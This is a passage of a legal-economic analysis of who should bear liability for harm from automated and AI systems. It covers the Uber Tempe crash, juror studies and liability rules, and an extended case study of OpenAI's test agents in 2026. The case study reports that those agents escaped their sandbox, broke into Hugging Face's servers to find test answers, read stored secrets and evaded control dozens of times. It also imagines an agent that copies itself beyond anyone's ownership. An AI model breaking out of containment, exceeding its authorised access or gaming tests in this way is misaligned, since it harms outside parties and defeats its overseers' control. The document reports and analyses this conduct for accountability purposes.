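Operators sometimes escape blame, as they did with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the mid-1980s it gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced them to the software. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little control over, tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. Prosecutors and courts should therefore be wary of the first account of who was at fault.

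### Why blaming the nurse buys no safety

Suppose the developer tests its model, the clinic chain monitors the assistant, and the nurse is liable for negligence. If the nurse skips the review, the chance of harm is 3% a year. A nurse with $50,000 can lose no more than that, so skipping the review costs the nurse an expected $1,500 a year. The review costs $5,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the nurse no financial reason to do it. Strict liability gives the nurse even less incentive, because the review saves only $500 when the nurse is also liable for harm that happens despite it.

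The nurse would need about $167,000 in assets before negligence liability made the review worthwhile. Across 1,000 such clinics, about 30 nurses a year would lose everything they own. Their patients would collect $1.5 million for $30 million of harm, and the nurses would be no more careful than before.

Losing a job or a nursing licence is a stronger threat. If an accident also ended a career worth more than about $117,000 to the nurse, the nurse would lose less by reviewing renewals than by skipping the review. But the threat works only if the chain allows enough time for review. A frightened nurse with 10 seconds per renewal may refuse many safe ones or click faster.

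### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the backup, responsible for taking over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Phone records showed that a television programme had been streaming to Vasquez's phone throughout the trip. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time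 to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

They found as much to criticise at Uber. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path. Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. They had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking.

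Uber had also weakened its human safeguard. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people. Uber then cut this to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage. They knew drivers broke the phone rules, because they had caught 18 doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. The company had 254 test drivers in Tempe alone, and no manager whose only job was safety.

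The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who watch a system that rarely requires them to act.

Only Uber could have taken most of the missing precautions. After the crash it went back to having two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

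Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the charging decision to Yavapai County because they had previously worked with Uber. Yavapai's county attorney concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, gave no reasons, and returned the case (Polk, 2019). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

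In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. The defence argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving Vasquez alone in the car, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

Vasquez is only a partial example of Elish's moral crumple zone. A driver who watched the road could probably have saved Herzberg, so some blame was fair. But the prosecution did little to prevent another crash. Backup drivers already risked losing their jobs for using a phone, and a criminal case against one of them gave no company a reason to put a second person in the car.

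### Recent cases

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had made it with AI for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers, and had not checked it. King Features ended its relationship with the writer, who had the least bargaining power of the three and suffered the clearest penalty. The supplier and the newspaper had also let the list through, though either could have caught the errors with a few searches.

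Courts that sanction lawyers for AI-invented citations have to choose between the individual and the firm. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to penalise the individual lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from the case but did not sanction their firm, which had already taken reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes.

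Both decisions make economic sense. A firm that has to pay will add a citation check to every filing. If it already has sensible controls and a lawyer ignores them, a penalty on the lawyer does more good than one on the firm. Unlike the nurse with 10 seconds per renewal, these lawyers had the time and tools to check their work.

### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave people invented stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

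When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, with the main driver failing to swerve away from the pedestrian and the backup failing to step in, the 786 people in the first study gave humans about 17 points more blame than machines.

The difference arose because people judged machines more leniently when they shared control with a person. A machine as main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was human, although it did the same thing in both cases. In a second study, of 382 people, a machine scored 76 when it drove alone and about 60 with a human backup. A company can therefore make its product look less culpable by adding a human backup, even one who does nothing useful.

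In the first study's statistical model, the machine scored about 60 points and the human about 77. If a jury divided a loss in that ratio, the machine's maker would bear 44% of it. That share would be too small to make the clinic's developer test its model, because testing costs $20,000 and would save the developer only $17,600 a year.

But participants were rating blame, not dividing money, so a real jury might split the loss differently. The gap also varied, from about 11 points in the fourth study to about 4 in the third, which used dilemmas between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and about 3 in the fifth, which had 2,000 participants. People are not always lenient towards machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites an experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

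*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports another experiment, which tested whether people allow for how hard it is to take over from a machine. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. If juries reason the same way, telling them about automation complacency may not be enough to protect the operator.

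### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) also reports its own experiment, with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and the deletion of a business's files. They first divided the fault among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then divided it again after being told that the AI could not legally be at fault.

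About 36% of the jurors had put some fault on the AI in at least one case. They gave 97 such verdicts, and in 71 of them part of the AI's share moved to the user, the victim or both. One juror had given 40% of the fault to the deployer, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. In the second round, this juror raised the user's share to 45% and the victim's to 25%, and lowered the deployer's to 30% even though the deployer had supplied the AI.

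The figure of 71 overstates the problem, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion moves some blame to the user and the victim. After allowing for that, the researchers found a shift towards the user or victim in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. In two of the four stories, the deployer also did nothing to cause the harm, so participants had good reason not to blame it. The participants all had degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors come from all backgrounds and deliberate together.

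One proposal would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, which would protect the victim when blame shifts to a user who has no money. It would not help in the 23 verdicts that shifted blame only to the victim, because a victim's own share of fault reduces the award under any of these rules.

### Whether fault pools on the richest party

Firms fear the opposite bias, in which jurors blame whichever party has the most money. The mock-juror study tested part of this fear. In the last round, the researchers explained how the law turns shares of fault into payments, and an on-screen calculator showed what each party would owe. Some jurors learned, for example, that a deployer with at least 51% of the fault could owe the victim's whole award.

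Few jurors used their knowledge of the threshold to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold after jurors heard the rule, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who never heard it. Across all the rules, jurors who knew the threshold were 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a finding that favoured the victim. One juror raised a deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, and explained the change by assuming the deployer had made a promise that the story never mentioned.

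The study did not tell jurors who was rich, so it did not directly test the deep-pockets theory. The earlier research it cites is mixed. Valerie Hans, who studied civil juries, found no support for the simple version of the theory. The jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were also suspicious of people who sued companies. In another study, people held both the developer and the user of a machine responsible, but expected the developer to pay more.

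Some of these attitudes can operate together. In the Benavides case, the jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the crash, but Tesla owed more than the whole loss.

Putting too much blame on a rich firm does less damage than putting too much on a poor operator. If juries always blamed the clinic chain despite its precautions, the chain would pay for the remaining $20,000 of harm a year. This would amount to strict liability and raise prices, but the chain would still have every reason to take care. If a jury wrongly blames the nurse, the victim collects at most $50,000 from someone who could not have acted differently.

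### Making the employer pay

Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. If the nurse skips the review, the clinic chain now expects to pay 3% of $1,000,000, or $30,000 a year, so it has a strong reason to spend $5,000 to give the nurse enough time.

The chain may also spend too much on checking that the review happened. Once it has paid for the nurse's time, it would spend up to another $25,000 on checks, although the review is worth only $5,000 more to society than it costs. Sampling a few renewals each week would keep the cost down.

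American law adds the employee's share of the fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares to get 64%, which passed the state's 60% threshold and made the employer liable for the whole award. This helps victims most where juries tend to blame the worker.

Vicarious liability generally does not cover independent contractors. If the chain replaced its employed nurses with freelancers, as newspapers have replaced staff writers, patients might again be able to collect only $50,000. A statute could close this gap by making a firm vicariously liable for anyone who supervises its AI system on its instructions.

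The same idea could cover an AI agent that replaced the clinic's nurse. The law could treat the agent's mistakes as an employee's and add the agent's fault to the clinic's. Without such a rule, a firm might reduce its liability by automating the job. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests that the rule might also discourage layoffs, since a firm could no longer escape blame by replacing staff with AI.

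The analogy has limits. Kolt (2025, *Governing AI Agents*) warns that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A clinic can retrain or dismiss a careless nurse, but it can only restrict an AI agent's tasks or change supplier. A rule that held only the clinic liable would leave out the developer, who can change the model.

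### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects some operators directly. A person in a position to control an authorised self-driving car while its automated feature is driving is the "user-in-charge" and, with some exceptions, is not criminally liable for how the car drives. Regulated companies are responsible for the driving, and insurers compensate people the car injures.

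Under section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, anyone who relies on this protection in a criminal case must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the main exception does not apply. That exception covers people who fail to take back control after the car has prompted them to and allowed them time. The user still counts as the driver for other duties, and the Act creates new offences for dangerous use and for using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

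Giving users immunity does little to reduce care here, because the law allows them to stop watching the road. The main risk is the handover. If a car could return control two seconds before a crash, its maker could shift the blame to a person with no chance to react. Regulators therefore have to set a realistic minimum time for the handover. Users also need the car's records to prove that the self-driving feature was on, and the company probably holds them.

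The Act's immunity would not have protected Vasquez or the driver in the Benavides case, because neither was using an authorised self-driving car. It leaves out people who supervise unfinished or partly automated systems, who are the most likely to take the blame. It is not yet protecting many others either. In September 2026, Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as to come.

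### Limits on indemnity clauses

Vicarious liability lets the patient collect from the clinic chain, but does not always stop the chain from collecting from the nurse. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had negligently injured a colleague. California, by contrast, requires employers to cover the losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs.

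Colorado already voids some indemnities between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. A similar ban on clauses that make individual operators repay firms would cost firms little. Suppose the chain's contract obliges the nurse to repay every award. If accidents happen in 2% of years with all precautions in place, and the nurse can pay at most $50,000, the clause is worth at most $1,000 a year on average to the chain, but a single accident could take everything the nurse has.

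The ban should not cover every indemnity. If a large hospital group promises to cover a small software supplier, the loss may fall on the firm best able to prevent it. An exception for deliberate harm would also make sense, so that a nurse who sabotaged the assistant could still have to repay the chain.

### Testing whether the operator had control

Lawmakers could also make an operator liable only if that person had a real chance to prevent the harm. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both knowledge and the ability to control. For a human operator, that means having enough time, the right information and the authority to intervene.

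| Operator | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island control-room staff | Hours | Misleading tank readings | Limited |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | About four minutes | Contradictory alarms | Full, in principle |
| Therac-25 technicians | None before the overdose | Display reported no dose | No use without a warning |
| Vasquez | About five seconds | Clear view of the road | Could brake or steer |
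| Lawyer filing a brief | Minutes or more | Legal databases | Full |
| Nurse with 10 seconds per renewal | Too little | Patient's record, unread | Can refuse a renewal |

The test would clear the Therac-25 technicians and the rushed nurse, and leave the lawyer liable. It would not protect Vasquez, who had the time and the view she needed to react. That is right for the last few seconds before the crash, but the test does not cover Uber's earlier decisions to remove the second person and ignore the footage. A court needs to ask separately whether the firm designed a job in which people were bound to lose concentration.

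Firms could try to satisfy the test on paper. A clinic chain might write a policy giving nurses full authority to reject renewals, and then reprimand those who work slowly. Courts should look at actual practice, including the average time nurses spent on each renewal and how managers treated those who refused one. Since the chain holds these records, it should have to prove that the nurse had control. Trials would take longer, and some careless operators would escape liability because the records were incomplete. The loss of deterrence would be small, because most operators cannot pay the damages.

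If operators without control owe nothing, firms might stop employing them. Losing the clinic's review would be a mistake, because it costs $5,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm. The chain would keep the nurse if it were liable for omitting the review. Removing a reviewer who has no time to read anything, however, saves money without adding risk.

The test is most useful in criminal law, where neither an employer nor an insurer can serve an employee's sentence. Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents would apply to whoever operates an agent, which could include an employee who started it on a manager's instructions. Congress could add a defence for employees who had no authority to change the agent's permissions or switch it off, while leaving the firm that set those permissions open to prosecution.

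## Applying the steps to the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack. The models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. As KQED pointed out, it had told them to hack, but not to break into another company.

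Several of the decisions are easier than usual in this case. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and operator. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI for the test. OpenAI can pay for harm of this size, but it was slow to notice what its models were doing.

### Discovery, harm and disclosure

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together most of these dates from OpenAI's disclosures.

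| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission. The tests continue. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff decide that they need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | Another alarm shows that agents have taken over an internal system. OpenAI makes repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests. |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. |
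| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has already stopped the intrusion, announces it. |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirms that its own models were responsible. It says so publicly the next day. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one last copy of the research models still running. |

OpenAI therefore connected the intrusion to its own models about ten days after it began and 55 days after the first sign of trouble. Accounts differ on how the company found out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) credits one of the company's own security alerts. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed to have learned only when Hugging Face told it.

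The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two groups did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the agents had got.

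OpenAI later told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other incidents that OpenAI has admitted, including a break-in at a nonpublic Australian government health portal. Google has since disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May.

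### Strict liability or negligence

Suppose a lab runs hacking tests every year. Without proper isolation and monitoring, there is a 10% chance that a model will break into someone else's systems and do $20 million of damage. These precautions cost $500,000 and lower the chance to 2%. The numbers are invented.

| Who is liable | Does the lab isolate and monitor? | Lab's yearly cost | Expected harm left with outsiders |
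|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| The lab, under negligence | Yes | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| The lab, under strict liability | Yes | $900,000 | $0 |

The lab would take the precautions under either strict liability or negligence, preventing $1.6 million of expected harm. The two rules differ only for tests worth between $500,000 and $900,000 to the lab, which it would run under negligence but not under strict liability.

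Some of those tests might be worth running. Suppose a test costs $900,000 and is worth $600,000 to the lab and $500,000 to companies that learn from it what attackers will soon be able to do. Its total value exceeds its cost, but a strictly liable lab would drop it. Ramakrishnan raises this objection to strict liability, and it has some merit because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards its products need. But labs have strong reasons of their own to learn what their models can do, so strict liability would probably stop few tests that are worth running.

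Hugging Face would have good evidence of negligence. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May, June and July, and the company has conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI can answer that no one person understood all the warnings, since the leaders who dealt with the July alarm did not understand what colleagues had seen in May. But courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, which gives labs a reason to pass warnings on.

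Much of this evidence is public only because OpenAI published it. Another victim might never learn which alerts a lab received and who dismissed them. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how burdensome precautions are. OpenAI (2026) said that its new controls slowed its research, and only OpenAI knows how much a week's delay harms it.

Both problems are reasons to prefer strict liability for harm that escapes from a lab's own tests. Courts could impose it by treating such tests as abnormally dangerous. OpenAI should almost certainly pay under either rule. The case for strict liability is less certain because it depends on a guess about how much outsiders gain from the tests.

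### One firm in every role

The split of the loss between developer and deployer is the most certain answer in this case because OpenAI is both. It has nobody to free-ride on, so if it is liable, it saves the whole $1.6 million by taking precautions.

The victim could also have taken precautions. OpenAI and other technology companies have urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, accuses OpenAI of pushing the cost of its own decisions onto others (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

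Calabresi's test supports LASST on who should pay. If five labs each spent $500,000 on isolation, they would spend $2.5 million in total. If 1,000 companies each spent $10,000 to protect themselves against escaped tests, they would spend $10 million and still miss some. OpenAI's advice is sound because companies need good security against criminals anyway, but that doesn't justify making them bear the loss. A court should reduce Hugging Face's award only if Hugging Face neglected ordinary security, which would be hard to argue because it caught and stopped the intrusion itself.

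The human operators were the researchers who ran the tests and the staff on call on 27 June, who decided to let the test continue. They had time to stop it, and apparently the authority, but lacked information that other teams held. OpenAI decides how its teams share warnings, so it should pay for the mistake. Making an engineer pay part of a $20 million loss would add almost nothing to safety.

Vicarious liability is an awkward way to make OpenAI pay for what the agents did. An employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that an employee has committed, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. The law could give agents duties and make their owners liable for breaches, but suing the company for its own decisions is simpler.

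### Payment, punishment and publicity

OpenAI expects to burn about $20 million in cash every four hours in 2026, so it can pay for this harm. A law requiring insurance would therefore add little. Insurance would matter more if similar agents shut down a hospital network or a power grid, because the damage could far exceed OpenAI's cover.

That larger risk is the best reason for punitive damages. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses of this kind. If they were set at the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times compensation, OpenAI would owe $200 million in total, which is less than it spends in two days. Nobody can say confidently whether that is too much or too little.

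Slow discovery calls for a different remedy, and a duty to report incidents would help most because the lab holds the logs. In the example, a strictly liable lab gains from isolation only if it pays for more than 31% of its intrusions. Yet some victims notice nothing, as Anthropic's intrusions showed, and although Hugging Face caught the agents, OpenAI had to work out whose they were. The case for a reporting duty is strong, but choosing the right multiplier for unreported intrusions is largely guesswork.

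California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents runs from discovery, so a lab that looks less carefully has longer to report. If the deadline had run from the alarm of 27 June, it would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. But security tools raise many false alarms, and a regulator who received all of them would learn little. The deadline could instead run from when a reasonable lab would have recognised the incident.

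Employees can also reveal incidents. OpenAI fired three researchers in October, and Nguyen and colleagues connect the dismissals to alarms the researchers had raised about internal processes. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who believe that raising an alarm could get them fired will raise fewer alarms.

Prosecution is hard to justify on the facts known so far, because OpenAI can afford damages and current hacking law requires intentional access. That would change if investigators found that executives knew agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue.

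Customers probably will not punish OpenAI much for harm to a third party, though some may conclude that its agents are hard to control and buy fewer of them. The company did delay the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, and the delay cost it money. But there is no way to tell how much of that decision came from fear of bad publicity, fear of regulators, or a sincere wish to fix the problem.

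### Investigations and lawsuits

State governments reacted first. On 3 August Iowa's attorney general announced a coalition of 15 states that told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, California, Montana and Florida. On 28 September Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

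LASST sued the next day in a California state court. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's laws on computer access and fraud by disabling safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek court orders but not damages.

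In *People of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November, the state is suing OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it over the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Bonta wants the court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

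Some of these remedies fit the economics better than others. The Unfair Competition Law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million, about 20 minutes of its spending. The total could be far larger if the court counted each customer who relied on a misleading promise. It is also difficult to take away profits from a company that is making heavy losses. An order to isolate tests properly could do more, but the judge would have to decide what counts as proper isolation, a question that strict liability avoids.

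Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face. Its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI has given the company access to its security tools. A victim that depends on good relations with a large lab may prefer this kind of help to a lawsuit, and the lab then pays less than the cost of the harm it did. This is a good reason for the state to sue even though the victim is a capable company.

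The federal government has mostly issued warnings. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the task force did not specify the consequences of refusing. Without a large, specific penalty, a lab may find it cheaper to hide an incident.

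### Whether "the agent did it" is a defence

OpenAI described its models as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". The description is accurate, and it could support an argument that nobody at the company did anything wrong.

In California, AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, bars defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a Canadian tribunal had already rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

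AB 316 does not make OpenAI strictly liable. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another party. OpenAI could therefore argue, without blaming the agent, that no reasonable lab would have expected its agents to do this. *Law at the Speed of AI* counters that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. If people know that agents exceed their instructions, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

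That reply is convincing here. OpenAI built the test to find out whether its models could break into computer systems, so a break-in was the most obvious risk. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved risk building the company's defence for it. They would first ask who set the goals, loosened the rules and resumed the tests.

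Their warning is right for deciding who pays, but they go too far in treating the models' behaviour as a distraction. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Investigators need to study that behaviour to learn which precautions would work, and the company that chose the training is responsible for the behaviour.

A jury could also shift blame to the victim, which AB 316 does not prevent. When mock jurors learned that AI could not legally be at fault, some moved its share of the blame to the user or the victim. OpenAI is the only user here, so the risk is that jurors would blame Hugging Face for weak security and reduce its award.

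The defence is stronger in criminal cases, where prosecutors usually have to prove what a person intended. This gap in criminal liability is one reason for the Hawley and Murphy bill.

### Rival proposals on the same facts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. This case gives some support to relying on existing law, because the victim is known and the company can pay.

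But existing law gives Hugging Face only a doubtful claim for its losses, so liability is a weak substitute for rules. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm to strangers, and the federal hacking statute bars suits over negligently designed software. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

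The draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would fill this gap by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face is one such third party. How much a right to sue changes a lab's behaviour depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. If Hugging Face had to show that OpenAI's monitoring was careless, it would win with the evidence that OpenAI published, but a victim of a more secretive lab might not.

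The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted two model bills that fit these facts imperfectly. One would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and rule out the defence that the model "acted on its own", as California already has. But that bill builds on product liability, and OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. The other would impose strict liability for the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm, and an intrusion that cost $20 million would probably not qualify.

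The Institute for Law & AI has advised Congress to ensure that a responsible person or company is liable whenever a model acts without human oversight. It also recommends a duty to test for unexpected abilities and, after deployment, duties to monitor, report and respond to harm. The liability rule could apply to an unreleased model and to a corporate victim. The reporting duty would not have covered the warnings of May and June, which came from internal work on models that OpenAI had not released. The duty to test again raises the question of how much testing is enough.

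### The same intrusion by a small firm

In a variation that changes only the operator, a security start-up with $300,000 in assets runs the agent, using a model it rents from a large developer, and the agent does the same $20 million of damage.

| Decision | OpenAI tests its own model | A start-up runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of liability | Strict liability | Negligence for the start-up, with the developer liable for what it cannot pay |
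| Developer and deployer | One firm, so no division | Joint and several liability |
| Human operator | The firm pays | The firm pays, but its owner may need a personal penalty |
| Ability to pay | Yes | Only 1.5% of the loss |
| Insurance | Adds little | Useful, even for part of the loss |
| Untraced harm | Duty on the lab to report | Duty on the developer as well, if it holds the logs |
| Reputation | A modest help | Weak, because the firm can close and reopen under a new name |
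| Likely excuse | The agent did it | The other firm did it |

The standard changes because the start-up has only $300,000 to lose. Suppose isolating its agent costs $25,000 and lowers the chance of an intrusion from 10% to 2%. Under strict liability, isolation saves the start-up 8% of $300,000, or $24,000, so it does not isolate the agent. Under negligence, a careful start-up owes nothing, so isolation saves the full 10%, or $30,000, and the start-up isolates the agent. It would lose that incentive if victims could prove carelessness less than five times in six.

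The developer's precautions therefore matter more. If the developer must pay the other $19.7 million, a system that detects dangerous use by its customers and lowers the annual risk by one percentage point is worth $197,000 a year to it. The developer could also refuse to rent its most capable models to firms that do not isolate their agents.

In this version, the developer can write contract terms that leave the start-up responsible for everything. The Future of Life Institute complains that large developers do this to small firms that cannot test or fix the model, and would void such terms. Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill proposed in Congress, a deployer that has not modified or misused the product can ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*.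 That protects the start-up from paying for the developer's mistakes, but a start-up that expects to be dismissed has no reason to spend $25,000 on isolation. Dismissal should therefore depend on the deployer having taken care.

A broader Senate draft would instead make both firms jointly and severally liable if both contributed, and cover financial harm, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. This fits the start-up case better because the victim can collect from the developer, while the start-up still stands to lose everything if it was careless.

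Insurance becomes a real option here, since specialist AI insurers sell policies as large as $20 million. But the fair premium for that much cover would be $400,000 a year even for a careful start-up, which is more than it owns. A law requiring full cover would therefore stop the start-up from running the agent, which is the right result unless the work is worth more than $425,000 a year. A $1 million policy would cost about $20,000 with isolation and $100,000 without it, and an insurer can check whether an agent has internet access. The smaller policy would be enough to make the start-up careful, but the developer would still bear most of the loss.

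The harder change is in tracing. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A start-up may keep poor records, and if it runs a downloaded model on rented servers, the model's developer has no logs either. The Linux Foundation launched a project in November 2026 to give agents verifiable identities, much as the domain name system does for websites. It would help victims find firms that register their agents, but careless or dishonest firms have the least reason to register.

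Lopez also imagines an agent that has copied itself to a server it pays for with its own funds, so it no longer belongs to anyone. No one has documented such an agent. If one appeared, the best remaining defendant would be the firm that let it escape, and a victim could find that firm only if someone had kept a record of which model it was and who had run it.
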